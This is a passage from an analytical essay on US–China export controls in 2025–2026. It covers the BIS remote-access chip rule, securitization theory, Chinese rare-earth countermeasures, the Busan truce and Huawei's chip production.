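Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The rule that BIS announced on 16 November 2026 and published on 19 November greatly limits such rentals.

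According to Morrison Foerster's analysis, the rule's new section, § 744.24, applies to data centres anywhere in the world, depending on where their customers are based. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the rule more narrowly, as aimed at data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

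An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. If a data centre in Norway plans to rent the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, its supplier needs a licence. For 700, the supplier does not need one under this section unless the operator runs linked sites that together exceed the limit. Two linked sites with 400 each would exceed it, at 12.6 million TPP. The rule can also cover an operator that starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips. The threshold is low for the industry, since Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips.

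Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies before the rule was published have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, or they will "face future export restrictions". The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Separately, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

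The "super intelligence" chips in the BIS rule are not a new category of product, and the term is poor evidence that officials saw a greater threat. Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) found the rule's wording in an unrelated notice about administrative hearings. Some agencies still write "AI", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

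*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to keep technology from being "exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security". Unusually, BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Moolenaar was part of the audience for this security claim, and he approved. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called China "our foremost enemy" and said that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI. Sullivan, who belongs to the other party, had already named that lead as the thing to protect. However, Moolenaar's committee exists to scrutinise China, so its approval is weak evidence of wider opinion.

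### How extraordinary the measures were

BIS issued the November rule without prior notice or public comment. Johnson cites a think tank's observation that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. BIS has normally used it for chips, issuing interim final rules that take effect first and invite comments afterwards.

| Rule | Main change | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China | Interim final; partly in force on release |
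| October 2023 | TPP limits; more countries | Interim final; in force a month later |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory; more equipment | Interim final |
| January 2025, AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licensing in three tiers | Interim final; never enforced |
| January 2025, foundries | Checks on who designed a chip | Interim final |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips | Final; in force on publication |
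| November 2026 | Remote access; five more countries | Interim final; in force on publication |

Skipping public comment is weak evidence of securitization, because the exemption that allows it comes from the 2018 statute and does not depend on an emergency. BIS even used the exemption in its January 2026 rule to relax a control. Narrowing a cloud policy that had stood since 2009 is better evidence, as is the attempt to require licenses for chip sales to the entire world.

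Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde recognized that a state can build special treatment of a threat into its institutions. Their example was Dutch dikes, which nobody has to justify by arguing again that floods are dangerous. American export control law is similar. Congress accepted in 2018 that the executive could act quickly on sensitive technology, and BIS has relied on that permission since.

### What the sales reveal

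Desecuritization fits the record poorly, although it would explain why Washington allowed sales of chips it had recently withheld. Officials still required licences and presumed they would refuse them for the best chips. They defended even the sales on security grounds, and ten months after the January rule they tightened the controls again.

Bargaining better explains the H20 restriction. In July 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had used it as a negotiating chip in trade talks with Beijing, and a government that thought each sale endangered its survival would be unlikely to accept 15% of the revenue. But the H20 was weak enough for officials to consider the danger small. The November rule is harder to classify. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) places it in the week of a planned presidential visit, when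 it could have served as leverage. The rule also followed Jensen Huang's departure as head of Nvidia, and Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal around him.

It is also possible that the audience never fully accepted the threat. Nvidia did not, and the administration was divided over chip sales to China. Yet both camps wanted to preserve the American lead and disagreed mainly about how to do it. Those who favoured sales argued that Chinese dependence on American chips would prolong the lead, while their opponents argued that more computing power would let China close the gap. Sullivan's claim was compatible with both positions, because a government can try to defend a lead either by withholding products or by dominating the market for them. If Washington gave up its limits on the best chips in exchange for a tariff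 concession, the case that chips had been desecuritized would be much stronger.

### Studies of official language

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied how Americans talk about AI as a security issue. They chose 25 texts, which they call speech acts, from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. They marked passages using a set of 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

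They found that government texts discuss AI in two ways. Threat-based texts name an enemy and call for urgent, exceptional action, while risk-based texts describe diffuse future harms and propose ongoing management. The 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentions China 696 times. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the codes assigned to the report, and "regulation" made up 3.34%. In Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. Two texts did not treat AI as a security matter. Most technical organisations saw humanity as what needed protection and called for international cooperation, which rivalry between states can obstruct.

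The comparison supports the view that an institution's task shapes its language, though a commission on national security could hardly have avoided that subject. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also suspect that Trump's first administration favoured the language of threats and Biden's the language of risks, but they call the evidence inconclusive. They chose the texts by judgement, and their counts measure what speakers said, not whether anyone accepted it. They also studied AI in general rather than chips. The chip rules mix the two styles. They name an adversary, as the language of threats does, but they also use thresholds, customer checks and the phrase "higher-than-normal risk", which belong to the language of risks.

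*The Securitization of Semiconductors* (2026) uses one theory to compare American and Chinese chip policy. It concludes that both governments present the supply chain as a matter of national security to control every stage of it, and that this also affects their allies. For the United States, that aim goes further than its export rules, which deny China certain products and work only because Washington can rely on stages in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

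### Real dangers and routine work

A common objection is that the danger may be real whatever officials say about it. AI has military uses, and a false claim can persuade an audience as well as a true one. The Copenhagen School does not deny this, but its members study how a claim succeeds rather than whether it is true, so their theory cannot settle whether the controls are wise. Some critics go further and argue that certain dangers, such as climate change, deserve securitization because nothing else will mobilise enough resources. Supporters of the chip controls could make the same argument.

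Other scholars doubt that speeches matter so much. Thierry Balzacq argued in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005) that a claim's success depends on circumstances, the audience's disposition and the relative power of speaker and listener. He later studied the policy tools governments use when they treat something as a threat. Didier Bigo argued in 2002 that police, border guards and other professionals make migration a security issue through their daily work, by sorting people by risk without announcing any emergency.

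The chip controls give them considerable support. In late August 2022, three weeks before Sullivan's speech, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed licences to send the A100 and H100 to China. The 2025 restriction on the H20 also began with a notice to the company. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presents the foundry rule partly as a response to requests from the public for clearer procedures. In May 2026, after exporters asked whether an older requirement had survived the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance confirming that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences (Holland & Knight, 2026).

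Sullivan's speech therefore cannot have started the controls. It gave a public reason for a policy that officials were already carrying out, and set a goal broad enough for later administrations to use. The people who write thresholds and answer exporters' questions worked out the details that determine whether a given chip may be exported.

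## How China responded

Chinese officials have contested the American claim that AI chips are a security matter. The day after BIS announced its remote access rule in November 2026, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said the United States had "generalized the concept of national security", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", by which it meant that Washington was regulating China's dealings with third countries, as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. Both outlets belong to the party-state, so their reports are good evidence of what officials said but poor evidence of their motives.

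### A broad doctrine of security

MOFCOM's complaint is in effect a demand for desecuritization, since accepting it would return chip exports to normal trade rules.

China's complaint about the controls is awkward because its own doctrine also treats the economy and technology as matters of national security. In April 2014 Xi Jinping set out a "holistic" view of national security at the first meeting of a new party commission on the subject. He listed eleven fields, including military, economic, cultural, ecological, and science and technology security. Political security, above all the Communist Party's hold on power, comes first, and economic security is the foundation. The National Security Law of 2015 wrote the doctrine into law. It lists sustainable economic development among the interests to be protected and requires the state to develop core technologies under China's own control.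 The Export Control Law of 2020 lets China respond in kind if another country abuses export controls to harm China's security and interests.

American officials who treat a lead in chips as a security interest are therefore using much the same reasoning that underlies Chinese law. China's defenders can answer that the Chinese doctrine mostly governs what China does at home, while American rules restrict whom a factory in Taiwan may serve. That distinction was fair until October 2025, when China's Ministry of Commerce claimed authority over goods made in other countries.

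The doctrine also makes securitization theory, which studies how issues are declared to be security matters, harder to apply to China. The government has already declared the economy and technology to be security fields, so it has few such declarations left to make, and its export controls are easier to study than its speeches.

### From gallium to rare earths

In July 2023, nine months after the first American chip rule, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that from 1 August exporters would need licences to ship gallium and germanium to any destination. Gallium is used in radar and fast-switching chips, and germanium in fibre optics and infrared equipment.

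On 3 December 2024, one day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China introduced a measure aimed only at the United States. Its first clause barred exports of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. According to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the second clause refused in principle all dual-use exports to the United States related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and required stricter checks on buyers of graphite.

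On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the requirement also covers alloys, oxides and permanent magnets made from them. The timing suggests that the tariffs prompted this step more than the chip controls did. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry had not banned the exports, but the resulting supply disruptions threatened factory production in the United States and Europe.

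China could do this because it held 91% of the world's rare earth refining capacity in 2024, according to an S&P Global figure cited in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). That is a larger share than TSMC has of the foundry market. In Farrell and Newman's terms, China had long had jurisdiction over the hub, but it created the laws and licensing offices to use it selectively more recently.

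### The autumn of 2025

On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule extending its Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. Until then, the restrictions did not automatically apply to a listed company's subsidiaries. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that the rule covers any company that listed companies own by half or more. BIS adds the stakes together. If one listed company owns 30% of a chip distributor and another owns 25%, their combined 55% stake makes the distributor subject to the restrictions even if it is not listed itself.

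MOFCOM responded on 9 October with notices covering lithium battery technology, some industrial diamonds and more of the rare earth trade. The most ambitious, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), required foreign companies to obtain Chinese licences for certain goods they had made outside China. It also included an ownership rule, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls a Chinese "50% rule".

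Nine days is a short time to design such a system, and its legal basis was older. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, traces that basis to Article 49 of regulations China published in October 2024. The American affiliates rule may have determined when MOFCOM used this power, but it can't explain why China created the power.

### A Japanese magnet under Chinese rules

Suppose a company in Japan makes magnets for electric motors, adding dysprosium bought from a refinery in China to help them keep their strength when hot. It wants to sell the magnets to a maker of chip equipment in the Netherlands. Each magnet is worth $200 and contains $6 of dysprosium.

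Notice 61 covered listed magnets and sputtering targets (the blocks of material from which factories deposit thin films on chips) if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. This $200 magnet contains $6 of dysprosium, or 3% of its value. The Japanese company would have needed a licence from MOFCOM to ship it to the Netherlands, but not to China. Building the magnet into a $1,000 motor would not have removed the requirement, because the notice also covered components, and the dysprosium would still be 0.6% of the motor's value. A finished $5 million machine with ten such motors would have fallen below the threshold, at about 0.001%.

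MOFCOM would then have considered how the goods would be used, and would in principle have refused foreign military buyers. It promised case-by-case decisions on goods for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below or memory chips with 256 or more layers, and on goods for AI research with potential military uses. China was thus claiming a say over the chip and AI industry, from which the United States was trying to exclude it.

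American rules also have a content test, but the usual threshold is 25% of value. That threshold would be useless for rare earths, which make up a tiny part of the price of almost everything that contains them. For AI chips, Washington relies instead on the foreign direct product rule, which depends on the equipment the factory uses. Notice 61 also had a similar rule, for listed goods that foreign factories made with Chinese mining, smelting or magnet-making technology. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq describes the notice as China's first use of these methods, which the United States had long applied to semiconductors.

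Enforcement would also have been similar. MOFCOM can't easily fine a company in Japan, but it can stop a Chinese refinery from selling to it, much as Washington can cut off a foundry's spare parts. Tracing the rare earths is harder, so the notice required each seller to give the next buyer a written declaration of the Chinese rare earth content, and applicants had to file documents with MOFCOM. Foreign companies would have been telling a Chinese ministry who buys their magnets and for what purpose, which would have given China a panopticon effect as well as a chokepoint effect.

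### The truce

The day after the notices, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. China suspended Notice 61 on 7 November, according to ChemRadar (2025), a database of chemical regulations. The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, so they never took effect. BIS suspended its affiliates rule for one year from 10 November.

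In September 2026 the two governments agreed to an extension of the truce, "but only a short one", according to CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026). On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027 (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). BIS extended the suspension of the affiliates rule to the same date. China also suspended its measures for two more months against 16 American entities on its export control list (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)) and 11 on its "unreliable entity" list, which bars companies from trading with or investing in China (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026)). Chinese companies must still apply before dealing with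 any of these entities.

| Measure | Introduced | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | September 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese controls on further rare earth trade, batteries and industrial diamonds | October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese refusal of gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
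| Chinese licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| US licences for advanced AI chips | October 2022 | In force; widened in November 2026 |

The truce covers the newest and broadest measures but not the older ones. BIS estimated that suspending the affiliates rule for a year would spare exporters only 245 licence applications. That figure understates the rule's effect, since many exporters would have dropped a customer rather than apply. China kept the licensing requirements that had disrupted factories in spring 2025, and it can slow approvals again without issuing a new rule.

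### August and November 2026

Other American agencies continued to impose restrictions on China during the truce. The Federal Communications Commission restricted Chinese telecom operators, testing laboratories, drones, consumer routers and submarine cables. It later restricted advanced robotics equipment and power inverters as well. On 31 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security added more than 40 Chinese entities to a forced-labour list, one day after American and Chinese trade negotiators spoke by video.

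China retaliated on 5 August. It began reviewing every export of drones and their key parts to the United States case by case, and it put six American entities on a countermeasure list for supporting sanctions over Xinjiang. It also penalised American testing companies and suspended factory inspections by American certification bodies. MOFCOM called the package "generally restrained" in Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). That is fair in one respect, because China did not reinstate its suspended rare earth controls.

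The same package included a national security review of imported printers and copiers. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reports both the review and the ministry's accusation that Washington overstretches the concept of national security. The concern about copiers has some basis, since a networked copier can store what it copies, but the FCC could make a similar argument about Chinese routers.

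After the chip rule of November, MOFCOM threatened countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way". Beijing does not appear to have taken any by the end of the month. On 24 November, a week after the threat, it extended its suspension of export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a MOFCOM think tank, described this as "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The delay may also be tactical, because the rule will not fully affect Chinese companies until its grace period ends in February 2027.

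### Chips made at home

China has also tried to reduce its dependence on American chips. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of a national chip investment fund, with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Its regulators have discouraged purchases of American chips even when Washington allowed them. In July 2025, shortly after the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether the chip had "backdoors" for tracking or disabling it. Nvidia said it had none. In September the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officers had instructions to block the H200. About two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch.

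This treatment makes sense if officials want domestic chipmakers to have customers without depriving AI developers of computing power. It also weakens Lutnick's case for sales, which required Chinese companies to be free to become dependent. And it is in tension with MOFCOM's complaints, since Chinese regulators cited their own security concerns to turn away goods that China accused the United States of withholding.

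Huawei is the leading domestic supplier. Its Ascend 910C, which joins two pieces of silicon in one package, has a TPP of roughly 12,500, or 79% of the Nvidia H100's. The Ascend 950 series, which Huawei announced in September 2025 for release during 2026, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 8,000. That is lower than the 910C's, although Huawei planned faster memory for one version. The company makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of the 910C and has more total computing power than Nvidia's 72-chip system of the same period, but uses about four times as much electricity.

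Production figures are less certain. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Together, these would have the computing power of about 475,000 H100s, which is less than Epoch AI's median estimate for the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Huawei may not meet that target, however, and not all of its chips are made entirely in China. It obtained 2.9 million pieces of silicon from TSMC, enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs.

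SMIC's difficulty in moving beyond the 7-nanometre process limits how good the next chips can be, and memory may limit how many can be made. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that the country's two big memory companies, CXMT and YMTC, had a record year in 2026, but that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei ships such memory under its own name without saying who makes it. The Japanese site すまほん!! reports in *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) that Huawei will present its own design at a conference in February 2027, but the design would still need a factory able to produce it.

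Rising prices also suggest a shortage of the same kind. In September, the Russian outlet CNews reported that Chinese producers had raised the prices of new AI chips by as much as 50% within two months (*Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ*, 2026). It named the soaring cost of memory from global suppliers as an obstacle to Chinese alternatives. Software is another gap. Huawei aims to make its Ascend chips able to run every AI model, according to the Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), a goal that implies they could not yet do so.

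### Restraint or escalation

Farrell and Newman reassessed their theory in *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025). They date "the true opening of the age of weaponized interdependence" to June 2025, when Washington announced a framework deal with China. In their view, the United States was learning how it feels to face methods it had eagerly used on others. The deal is also the best evidence that China's rare earths chokepoint works as coercion. The United States had restricted sales of chip design software to China in May, and it lifted the restriction in early July, while rare earths were still scarce.

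BIS suspended the affiliates rule after about six weeks, and most of Notice 61 never took effect. Both governments have since renewed the suspensions, and China kept rare earths out of its retaliation in August. One reading is that each government has reason to be careful because the other can halt its factories.

The other reading is that each use of a chokepoint prompts another. The affiliates rule came shortly before the October notices, which led to the tariff threat. BIS then announced its remote access rule on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding, a brief hug and talk of managing differences, and quotes a consultant who thought farm trade much easier to advance than chips. The meeting produced no agreement on rare earths or advanced technology.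 Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Ganglani that the focus of the dispute had moved from tariffs to export controls, and that negotiators might work until the January deadline.

Both readings can be partly right. Suppose a new control would benefit Washington by 3 units and Chinese retaliation would harm it by 10. The control then makes sense only if the chance of retaliation is below 30%. A rule that hits many Chinese companies at once, as the affiliates rule did, makes retaliation likely, so Washington backs off. A narrower rule on rented computing power may keep the chance below 30%. China has to weigh the risk of American retaliation in the same way, which would explain why it responded to the FCC with measures on drones and printers and held back its strongest one.

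The restraint may not last, because both sides are working to reduce the harm that retaliation can do to them. If American companies find other sources of magnets and the harm from retaliation falls from 10 to 5, the same control is worth imposing even at a 59% chance of retaliation. Better Chinese chips would likewise leave Beijing with less to lose. New refineries and chip factories take years to build, whereas the current suspensions last two months at a time. The record since Busan is a reason to expect restraint on the measures the truce names, but much less of a reason to expect it on chips, which the truce leaves out.
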